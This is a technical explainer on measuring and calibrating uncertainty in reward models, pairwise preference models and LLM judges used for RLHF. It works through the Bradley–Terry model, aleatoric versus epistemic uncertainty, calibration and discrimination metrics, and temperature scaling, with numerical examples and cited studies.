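# Uncertainty quantification for pairwise preference classifiers: which methods are well calibrated enough to guide decisions

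## What does a preference classifier predict, and what can it be unsure about?

A preference classifier takes a prompt and two candidate responses and predicts which response people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a classifier on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to produce responses that the classifier scores highly. The classifier can score far more responses than people could read. Developers also use classifiers in place of human graders to pick the better of two systems' answers. In both uses, the classifier's mistakes can affect the results. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to give each prediction a number that is high when the prediction is likely to be wrong, so that users don't have to accept every prediction at face value.

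### Three kinds of classifier

A reward model scores one response at a time. In the standard design, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers add a small linear layer to a language model to convert its internal state at the last token into a single number. Comparing the scores of two responses gives the preference. Because a reward model generates no text, it is fast enough to supply the reward at every step of RLHF. It is also used for best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

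A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses as one sequence and outputs one score for the pair. It never scores a response alone, so it cannot act as an ordinary reward. But some training algorithms need only the differences between responses to the same prompt, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a pairwise model directly for those. The order of the two responses can sway the score, so Xu and colleagues trained on every pair in both orders, flipping the label when they swapped the responses.

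An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare two responses. A widely copied prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. Judges grade benchmarks and also produce preference labels in place of people. AlpacaFarm, for example, used them to simulate the human feedback in RLHF, according to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026). A judge that reasons at length before its verdict can take many times as long as a reward model. Some developers now train models to write a judgement and then a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) classifies these "generative reward models" separately from off-the-shelf judges, but the term LLM judge can cover both because both reach a preference by generating text.

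### From scores to a probability

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, the formula becomes

p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

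where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the responses and σ is the logistic function. The difference between the two rewards is the margin. Suppose a reward model gives one response 2.1 and the other 0.7. The margin is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response four times in five.

Training fits the rewards to recorded choices by minimising, on average over the pairs,

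loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response people chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. In the example the loss is 0.22 if people chose the response with the higher score and 1.62 if they chose the other. The penalty for confident mistakes is what gives the output its claim to be a probability. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39, which is to say at a predicted probability of 0.80. Wider margins cost more on the dissenting fifth than they save on the rest. Whether trained models really end up calibrated, with 80% of their 80% predictions correct, is an empirical matter.

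A pairwise preference model uses the same loss, but with its single score in place of the difference. For an LLM judge, the margin is the log-probability of verdict A minus that of verdict B, and the logistic function converts this margin into a probability. A judge that is only prompted has not been trained in this way to match its verdicts to human choices.

The formula depends only on the margin between the two rewards, so rewards of 102.1 and 100.7 give the same prediction as 2.1 and 0.7. An absolute reward, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it, "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". Adding a term that depends only on the prompt changes the rewards but not the preferences, so two reward models can give very different scores and still agree on every pair. Xu and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty of a score is ill-defined, and therefore use a pairwise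 model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, keeps reward models and adds a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls scores towards zero. Xu and colleagues' objection is sound for raw scores but much weaker for uncertainty about preferences, because any offset common to the two responses cancels when uncertainty is measured by the spread of margins.

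### Two ways to arrive at 50:50

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of a classifier's uncertainty that more training data would not remove, such as uncertainty from real disagreement among people. Suppose a prompt asks for a poem about rain, and readers split evenly between two good responses. A classifier that outputs 0.5 is correct, and a thousand more labels would not change its output.

If the prompt is in Swahili and the classifier learned only from English comparisons, it may also output 0.5, even when one answer is plainly wrong and nearly every Swahili speaker would choose the other. Here the 0.5 reflects epistemic uncertainty, a gap in the classifier's training that labels from Swahili speakers could fill. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast not knowing whether a coin will land heads or tails with not knowing whether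 the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person can be equally unsure about both, but can look up only the meaning of the word. They also concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if a decision has to be made immediately. It starts to matter when the decision-maker can abstain, wait, or collect more information.

The usual measure of total uncertainty is predictive entropy,

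H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It peaks at 0.693 nats when p is 0.5, falls to 0.50 when p is 0.8 and reaches zero when p is 0 or 1. Entropy depends only on p, so it is the same for the poems and the Swahili question.

To separate them one needs more than one opinion. Let θ stand for the parameters of a classifier, and consider all the settings of θ that the training data leave plausible, each with its own prediction p_θ. In practice a handful of trained models, an ensemble, stands in for that whole range. The entropy of the average prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

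H(average of p_θ) = I(label; θ) + average of H(p_θ).

The last term is the entropy that remains on average once θ is fixed, and it counts as aleatoric. The middle term, which counts as epistemic, is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, or how much one would learn about the label by finding out which θ is correct. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this quantity in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to choose which examples to label, including preference pairs. They interpreted it as disagreement, which is large when each parameter setting gives a confident prediction but the average prediction is uncertain.

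Small ensembles show the split at work. All three in the table predict 0.5 on average, so all three have the same total entropy.

| Members' predictions | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |

Two members at 0.5 agree that the pair is a toss-up, as they should for the poems. Members at 0.05 and 0.95 make confident but opposite predictions, so about 0.20 nats of the uncertainty are aleatoric and 0.49 epistemic. The epistemic term can be small even when members disagree about the winner, as in the middle row, where they pick opposite winners at 70% confidence. With a single model, the term is zero by construction, however little the model has learned about the pair.

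Users can't vary the parameters of an LLM judge behind a commercial interface. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) instead places a small statistical model on top of the judge. The model treats the judge's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels, adds any real labels, and splits the resulting entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is disagreement within the pool of experts, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about how the pool's opinions are distributed. Lail tested this on 500 three-sided dice of known bias, with GPT-5.6 Terra predicting the distribution of rolls from a verbal description. As real rolls were added, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true 0.892. Dice are an easier test than human preferences, whose true odds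 are almost never known.

### Trouble with the definitions

The equation is exact, but researchers disagree about what its terms mean, and three different measures are all called epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a belief split between two extreme models, a sharper version of the 0.05 and 0.95 ensemble. Epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible here if it is measured by mutual information. It is close to zero under a rival set of axioms, which define it by how many models remain plausible, because the data have ruled out all but two. A third approach measures how far an input lies from the training data, so it can't give a value for this example without that distance.

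"Irreducible" is also ambiguous. If people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce this cycle, so a reward model will stay uncertain about these pairs however many labels it gets. A pairwise preference model could fit them. Some of the schools of thought that Kirchhof and colleagues review would call the leftover error aleatoric, because no amount of data removes it within the chosen type of model. Others would call it epistemic, because a better type of model would remove it.

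Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite 2024 measurements on image classifiers in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Estimates that rank inputs almost identically are interchangeable for most purposes, even if they are meant to measure different things. Whether the same is true of preference classifiers needs to be tested separately.

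The objection most relevant to preference data comes from Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Young proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both the mutual-information term and the part that vanishes with more training data. The proof uses a case much like the Swahili one. All training examples come from one region, where labels are coin flips. In another region, a hidden bit decides whether a label is 1 with probability 0.05 or 0.95. A model with no information about the bit has 0.49 nats of epistemic uncertainty there, like the last ensemble in the table, and a million more examples from the first region would not change that. A single label from the second region reduces it to about 0.12. A real language has far more than one unknown bit, so one label would help much less. But more English comparisons may still do nothing to reduce uncertainty about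 Swahili, so calling uncertainty "reducible" means little without specifying which data will be collected.

### Is the noise in the label or in the reward?

The Bradley–Terry formula also determines where randomness enters. *RewardUQ* states the assumption that each response has one definite reward and that the label is a weighted coin flip, with odds set by the reward margin. All aleatoric uncertainty lies in that flip and none in the reward, so if several reward models disagree about the reward by more than a constant offset, the disagreement is epistemic. On this view, "aleatoric" means the entropy of the label, and if readers split about evenly between two poems, the poems must have almost equal rewards.

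The alternative is to treat the reward itself as noisy. The model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward, then averages over the noise to get the preference probability, which pulls it towards 0.5. With the earlier margin of 1.4 and a variance of 2 for each reward, the predicted probability drops from 80% to about 70%. Aleatoric uncertainty now also includes the variation in how people value a single response.

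A crude joke that half of readers love and half hate shows why this extra freedom is useful. The joke may tie with a bland but acceptable answer. Against a clearly bad answer, the bland one wins nearly always, while the joke wins perhaps a little more than half the time. Bradley–Terry cannot reproduce this, because the tie forces the joke and the bland answer to have equal rewards, and equal rewards force equal odds against the bad answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin between rewards.

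They also prove that pairwise labels alone cannot determine the mean and the variance in their version, which uses Gaussian noise throughout. Means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 92% preference, and so do means of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 2. The scale of a variance learned from these labels is therefore arbitrary. They show that adding two coarse labels per response, for whether it clears a low and a high bar of quality, is enough to determine both quantities. They derived these labels from the scores of other reward models and LLM judges, so the reliability of the scale depends on those scores. Most work on reward models keeps the simpler assumption, so readers have to check which assumption a paper makes when it uses the word "aleatoric".

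### Methods and decisions

The estimates that need the least computation use one model's output, either its margin, its probability or the entropy of that probability. An LLM judge can also state its confidence in words, or give several verdicts whose agreement serves as a score. Ensembles compare several trained models. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one model many times with random units switched off. Bayesian approximations, chiefly the Laplace approximation, put a Gaussian around the trained weights and measure how much the prediction varies under it. Distance-based methods, such as the one Xu and colleagues use, assign higher uncertainty to pairs far from the training data.

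An uncertainty estimate might guide four decisions, which do not all need the same kind of uncertainty. First, a user may accept a verdict or let the classifier abstain, as in *SCOPE* (2026), a method for LLM judges. Total uncertainty suits this decision, because a verdict is as unsafe on a toss-up as on a pair the classifier has not learned to judge. Second, a user may refer the pair to a better judge, human or machine. Xu and colleagues argue that only epistemic uncertainty should trigger a referral, because a stronger judge cannot settle a question on which people differ. Third, developers may choose which pairs to label next, where the aim is again to spend money on pairs whose labels would reduce epistemic uncertainty. Fourth, they may subtract a penalty from the reward during training where the reward model is uncertain, so that the language model gains less from scores that are high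 only by mistake.

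## How can you check whether the uncertainty is right?

Evaluators check an uncertainty estimate by comparing it with people's choices on pairs the classifier did not see in training. They measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and discrimination, which is how well the estimate separates wrong verdicts from right ones. A classifier can do well on one of these and poorly on the other.

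### Calibration, worked by hand

A verdict's confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the response it picks, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. Evaluators group verdicts into bins of similar confidence and find the share of right verdicts in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence. Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs:

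| Confidence bin | Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.80 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of verdicts in each bin: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.07. The model's confidence is off by 7 percentage points on average, and it is too high in every bin.

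Suppose another classifier is also right on 75 of the 100 pairs but always gives a confidence of 0.75. All its verdicts fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Yet its confidence doesn't help find the 25 errors. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that binned measures can unfairly favour this kind of collapsed predictor.

Two other measures, the Brier score and log loss, need no bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − z)², where p is the confidence and z is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability given to the response people chose. Reward models minimise this same quantity in training. Both measures are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. The reward model in the table has a Brier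 score of 0.175 and a log loss of 0.53. The constant classifier does worse on both, at 0.188 and 0.56, despite its perfect ECE.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of how to combine many LLM judges, uses these two scores as its main measures of calibration. This is loose, because most of a Brier score usually has nothing to do with calibration. Changing the reward model's three confidence levels to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 would bring its ECE to zero but lower its Brier score only from 0.175 to 0.170. The remaining 0.170 depends on how well the model separates easy pairs from hard ones.

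### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.69 for the reward model in the table and 0.5, the chance level, for the constant classifier. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so stretching or squeezing them changes the ECE but not AUROC.

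Errors can also vary in size. For example, when evaluators know what share of people prefer each response, they can measure how far the prediction is from that share. They can then rank the pairs by uncertainty and by size of error, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. With right-or-wrong outcomes, this rank correlation is harder to interpret than AUROC, because the many ties keep it below 1 even when the uncertainty perfectly separates wrong predictions from right ones.

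A risk–coverage curve is closer to how people use a classifier. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of cases the classifier does not reject. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If users accept only the reward model's most confident bin, they get 40% coverage and a 10% error rate. Adding the middle bin raises coverage to 80% and the error rate to 20%. At full coverage the error rate is 25%, which is the constant classifier's error rate at every coverage level.

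Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this area gives too much weight to a single very confident mistake, which dominates the error rate when few verdicts have been accepted. It proposes dividing accepted errors by all pairs instead of accepted pairs, which gives 4%, 16% and 25% for the same three points.

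With real judges too, the better-calibrated confidence score can be worse at discriminating between right and wrong verdicts. *SCOPE* tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, on human preferences from MT-Bench. The confidence that the judge stated in words had an ECE of 0.146, better than the 0.239 of the probability it gave to its verdict token. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.497, against 0.658 for the token probability. *SCOPE* computed ECE and AUROC on the same verdicts, 73% of which were right. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would therefore have chosen the stated confidence, which was no better than chance at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

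*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports a similar split between calibration and error ranking in a family of models that output probabilities for decisions in fields such as law and medicine. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, is the best at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers, despite a higher ECE. When it abstains on the fifth of hard decisions where it is least confident, its accuracy on the rest is 94.7%, compared with 92.5% for the smallest model.

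### Counting each pair in both orders

The table used each model's confidence in the response it predicted would win, so the order of the responses did not matter. Many evaluations instead bin the probability that the first response wins, and preference datasets often put the response people preferred in first position. The first response then wins every comparison, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, and the ECE of the reward model in the table is 0.31 instead of 0.07.

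The remedy is to add a swapped copy of every pair, with p replaced by 1 − p and the label flipped. In the example, the 28 right verdicts at 0.80 now share a bin with the flipped copies of the 12 wrong ones, so the accuracy there is 70% again. *RewardUQ* evaluates all its models this way. The reliability diagram is then symmetric about its centre, and an overconfident model produces a line that is too flat, below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left.

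For a reward model, the swapped prediction can be calculated from the original one. A pairwise preference model or LLM judge has to run again, because its answer may depend on the order. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, a single run looks confident, but the average over both orders is 0.5. *SCOPE* averages the two probabilities, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) averages the two score gaps before computing a judge's ECE. Both results describe a judge that runs twice on every pair. Anyone who plans to run it once should test single runs, with the order chosen at random.

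An LLM judge may also produce more than one output, so evaluators have to say which they are testing. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, judges gave both scores and a verdict, and in 11.6% of decisive comparisons the verdict went to the lower-scoring response.

### Bins, small samples and pooled data

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives an example in which nine predictions in five bins have an ECE of 0.10. With ten bins, the same predictions have an ECE of about 0.18. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins contain so few verdicts that the accuracy measured in each bin is mostly noise. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of verdicts, which reduces the bias, though Pavlovic notes that others still found inconsistent rankings of models.

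Noise also raises ECE, because the formula takes the absolute size of each gap. On 100 pairs, a perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidences in the table would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so the 0.07 is weak evidence of miscalibration. On 10,000 pairs, the ECE due to chance would be only about 0.005.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) compared pooled and per-benchmark calibration for Jev, a model trained to give calibrated decisions and tested as a detector of AI alignment failures. Its ECE was 0.047 across all benchmarks pooled. On single benchmarks the median was 0.168, where perfect calibration would have given 0.074. Jev still ranked cases well within a benchmark, with a median AUROC of 0.905. The pooled ECE was lower because probabilities that were too high on some benchmarks cancelled out ones that were too low on others. An ECE from a mixture of topics is therefore not a reliable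 measure of a preference classifier's calibration on, say, medical questions.

Selection can also break calibration. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani and Joshi, 2026) studied relevance scores at Microsoft's advertising business, where filters and rerankers remove most items before an auction. Scores that were calibrated over all items were not calibrated over the items that remained. Recalibrating them at the point of decision cut the ECE on those items by 60–80% in a live test. Best-of-N sampling should have the same problem, since the top-scoring response out of N is more likely than the others to have a score that is too high.

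### Why epistemic uncertainty needs a second label

All the measures so far test total uncertainty. If a classifier outputs 0.5 for both the poems and the Swahili answers, and the first response wins half the time in each group, its ECE is zero, so ECE can't distinguish real ties from ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding more items with one label each doesn't help, but adding a second, independent label to each item does. Two readers will often disagree about the poems, while two Swahili speakers will nearly always agree about the Swahili answers.

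The rate of disagreement gives a number to test against. Let m be the average share of people who prefer the first response, over all pairs with the same prediction, and let d be how often two annotators of the same pair disagree. The variance of the true shares within that group is

variance = m(1 − m) − d/2.

When the preference probability has a mean m of 0.5 and two annotators disagree on half the pairs, its variance is zero, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If they never disagree, the variance is 0.25 and all the uncertainty is epistemic. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the variance is 0.10. An ensemble with members at 0.3 and 0.7 has a variance of only 0.04, so it would understate the epistemic uncertainty on these pairs. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with an error measure that adds the gap in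 the mean to the gap in the second moment, and uses the same pairs of labels to correct both.

Evaluators who have only one label per pair can run a weaker test, which follows from the definition of epistemic calibration in *Can we trust our models?* (2026). They take all pairs where an ensemble's average predicted probability that one response wins is 0.7, and split them by how much the members disagree. That response should win 70% of the time in both halves. If it wins only 55% of the time where disagreement is high, the average alone is misleading. But passing this test does not show that the amount of disagreement is right. In a toy problem in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low after training on plenty of data, while its predictions were still wrong.

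*Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) goes further and argues against using calibration error on such models at all. In its example, a model's distribution over the mean of some data is centred on 0, and the true mean of 0.5 is well within the plausible range. Averaged over that distribution, the forecast puts half of the observations below zero, but only 31% fall there. The model has a calibration error even though its uncertainty about the mean was reasonable. This is a good reason not to reject a model over its ECE alone. But the error still matters for decisions, because a user who acts on the 50% forecast will see 31%.

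### Whose preference counts as the right answer?

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. If the test label comes from one annotator picked at random, it will be A 70% of the time, and a prediction of 0.7 is calibrated. If the label is the majority vote, it will always be A, and the same prediction looks badly underconfident. Evaluators can also use the 70% share itself as the target, which lets them score each pair separately, without grouping predictions into bins, but requires many annotators per pair.

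*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier's measured calibration depends heavily on whether its confidence is compared with the majority label or with the human vote shares. The paper used a language-inference dataset with 100 human votes per example, whose examples were chosen because people disagreed about them. Predictions that exactly matched the vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier of the time. Rescaling RoBERTa's confidence reduced its ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

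The best method for LLM judges also depends on which target you use. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B with the Brier score as its reward. Rescaling the untrained judge's confidence gave a slightly lower ECE than this training (0.083 against 0.088), but the trained judge had a lower squared distance from the preference shares (0.076 against 0.084) and a clearly lower Brier score (0.095 against 0.122). The preference shares came from ten votes per pair by Gemini 2.5 Flash playing random personas, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn a distribution of preferences, but not that it learned the distribution of human preferences.

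Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, make the population share the definition of calibration. They let each reward model in a weighted ensemble vote for the response it scores higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε,

where p̂ is the weighted share of reward models that vote for a response and p* is the share of people who prefer it. Their main theorem is that an ensemble with a number of members proportional to 1/ε is always enough. Opinion polls give the intuition: a random sample of k people misses the true share by a squared error of p*(1 − p*)/k on average, which is at most 0.01 for 25 people. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues train members one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets,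 ensembles of two to four models built from Llama-3-8B came closer to the recorded shares than any single reward model that votes all-or-nothing could.

That is a low bar, because a single Bradley–Terry model can output a probability such as 0.7, which the comparison ignores. Members of a pairwise calibrated ensemble disagree because people disagree, so it would be a mistake to treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which is how most work on ensembles treats it. The test labels are also noisy, so even a perfect ensemble would show a squared error of about 0.05 with four annotators per pair and a true share of 0.7.

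When a question has a correct answer, the vote share is the wrong target. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) points out that a 60% vote share is calibrated only if the majority is correct on 60% of such questions, which may not be the case. Suppose five annotators work independently and are each right 80% of the time. If they split four to one, the majority answer has about a 98% chance of being correct, well above its 80% share.

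Benchmarks with one fixed correct answer favour extreme confidence. In JudgeBench, for example, one answer in each pair is objectively correct, so the ideal prediction is always 0 or 1. A correct verdict has a log loss of 0.36 at a confidence of 0.7, and 0.01 at 0.99. This is appropriate for arithmetic, but a classifier tuned to do well on such pairs can be far too confident about poems, where the true share of readers who prefer one poem to the other may be 0.7.

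*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna as a judge to predict which answer a described student would prefer, a task where taste matters. Two of the authors labelled the same comparisons. Where the judge's confidence was between 0.7 and 0.9 (0.80 on average), the authors chose the answer it predicted only 66% of the time, so it was overconfident. Its confidence did follow human disagreement, since the authors agreed with each other on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least sure and on 82% where it was most sure. Two people would agree 82% of the time if opinion split 90 to 10 on every pair, so even there a confidence near 1 would be too high for predicting one person's choice. Two authors are a small sample, and neither was one of the students.

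### What each decision requires

Sorting pairs by uncertainty requires only discrimination. If a team can check only 500 verdicts, it picks the 500 least certain, and doubling every uncertainty value would not change that list. As Park and colleagues note, the same is true of best-of-N sampling, because the winning response depends only on the order of the scores.

Accepting verdicts above a fixed threshold needs calibrated values. Suppose an error costs 10 and referring a pair to a better judge costs 1. Accepting a verdict with probability p of being right has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), which is below 1 only when p exceeds 0.9. In general, the user should accept when

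p > 1 − (cost of referral ÷ cost of an error).

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) restates it for modern classifiers. The rule assumes that the better judge always labels the referred pair correctly. If that judge is wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost of a referral is 1.5 and the threshold drops to 0.85.

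For the reward model in the table, a stated confidence of 0.95 suggests an expected cost of 0.5 per accepted verdict, half the cost of a referral. Its actual accuracy in that bin is 0.90, so accepting saves nothing. Errors elsewhere on the scale may be harmless. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p is on, so a verdict at 0.97 that should be at 0.93 is accepted either way. A low ECE is useful when the costs are not yet known. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that if calibration error is small, no remapping of the probabilities can improve decisions much at any threshold.

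Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Users can ignore the stated probabilities and set the threshold on their own labelled pairs, as *Chinese Decision* recommends. Conformal methods add a guarantee on the error rate. Ten labelled items per benchmark were enough to raise Jev's median F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.71 to 0.79. No threshold helps when an estimate has an AUROC of 0.5, because the accepted verdicts would be wrong as often as the rejected ones.

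Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward during training is more demanding than sorting by uncertainty, because the size of the penalty matters as well as the order, and the penalty must be in the same units as the reward. ECE computed on verdicts does not test this, which is one reason *RewardUQ* also checks the calibration of upper and lower confidence bounds.

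## How far can a single model's own probability be trusted?

The uncertainty estimates that take the least compute come from a single model's output: its margin, its probability or entropy, or the confidence that an LLM judge states in words. In most of the 2026 evidence, wider margins and higher token probabilities go with fewer errors, but the values need correction before they can be read as probabilities. Stated confidence is harder to assess because the results for older and newer judges conflict.

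### Margin, probability and entropy give the same ranking

When a prediction has only two outcomes, the size of the margin, the probability of the chosen response and the predictive entropy carry the same information, so sorting pairs from most to least confident by any of them gives the same order. If m is the margin, the probability of the chosen response is σ(|m|), which rises with |m|. Entropy falls steadily as that probability rises from 0.5 to 1.

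| Size of margin | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The scales rank the pairs in the same order of certainty and differ only in how they space them. Raising the margin from 3 to 5, for example, adds only 0.04 to the probability. The spacing matters if someone averages the values or subtracts them from a reward, but it doesn't affect AUROC or which pairs look least certain. *SCOPE* relies on this equivalence when it applies its acceptance threshold to entropy, then converts entropy back to a probability to compute ECE and AUROC.

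*SCOPE* uses the probability the judge gives its verdict token, normalised over the tokens A and B alone. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. For any given judge and prompt, both measures rank verdicts in the same order.

When a judge can also call a tie, top probability and entropy no longer always rank pairs the same way. Suppose the judge gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 on one pair and 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on another. The first pair has the higher top probability, which suggests more certainty, but also the higher entropy (1.04 nats against 0.95), which suggests less.

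### Correcting the values without changing the order

Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same number T before applying the logistic function:

p = σ(m / T).

A temperature T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Users pick the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled pairs held out from training.

The reward model from the earlier calibration table was right 55%, 70% and 90% of the time at confidences of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Those confidences correspond to margins of 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. Dividing the margins by the best T, about 1.43, shrinks them to 0.28, 0.97 and 2.06 and lowers the confidences to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.89. The ECE drops from 0.07 to 0.02, though this is a little optimistic because the same 100 pairs were used for fitting and testing. The AUROC stays at 0.69 because the order of the pairs doesn't change.

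Platt scaling adds an intercept:

p = σ(a × m + b).

The intercept b is useful when the target is whether a verdict was right and m is the size of the margin, because it lets the confidence at a margin of zero differ from 0.5. If the target is the probability that the first response wins, swapping the responses must turn p into 1 − p. This requires b = 0, which reduces Platt scaling to temperature scaling with a = 1/T.

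As long as a is positive, neither method changes the order of the pairs, so neither can improve AUROC or move the risk–coverage curve. But fitting a separate temperature for each topic can change the order of pairs from different topics.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* applies temperature scaling to LLM judges that grade each response from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The margin is the average gap between the two responses' grades. For Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, the fit multiplies each gap by 0.50, which is a temperature of 2. A gap of 2 points then means a 73% preference instead of the 88% it would mean without scaling. The ECE against human votes on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, fell from 0.14 to 0.03, the lowest of the eight judges. Users have to fit the temperature for each judge, because the multiplier varied from 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.60 for Qwen3.5-27B,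 so a 2-point gap means a 67% preference from the first and 77% from the second.

The correction matters a good deal when combining many verdicts. The paper used the judges' verdicts to estimate each chatbot's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses. Using the rescaled probabilities instead of hard wins and losses cut the ratings' average error, measured against ratings from human votes, from 45.9 points to 17.9, but barely changed the order of the chatbots.

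### Trained classifiers

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without preference pairs. They collected 186,000 chatbot responses from real conversations and had a language model grade each user's reaction from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict the grade. The reward is the expected grade, so the margin between two responses cannot exceed 3.

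One study tested calibration on the medium-difficulty pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models prefer correct answers over merely well-presented ones. With Platt scaling fitted on half of the pairs, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half was 2.76%. The study reports an ECE of 8.81% for ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model built on Llama 3.

A low ECE after Platt scaling is weak evidence by itself that a model's margins are informative. If the margins had nothing to do with accuracy, the fit would set the slope *a* close to zero and reproduce the constant classifier described earlier, whose ECE was zero. Peng and colleagues provide better evidence by showing that the margins separate easier pairs from harder ones. When they kept only verdicts with a margin above 0.2, about half of the total, accuracy was 87%, compared with 77% or 78% across all pairs, depending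 on the size of the model. The discarded half must therefore have been right only about 67–70% of the time.

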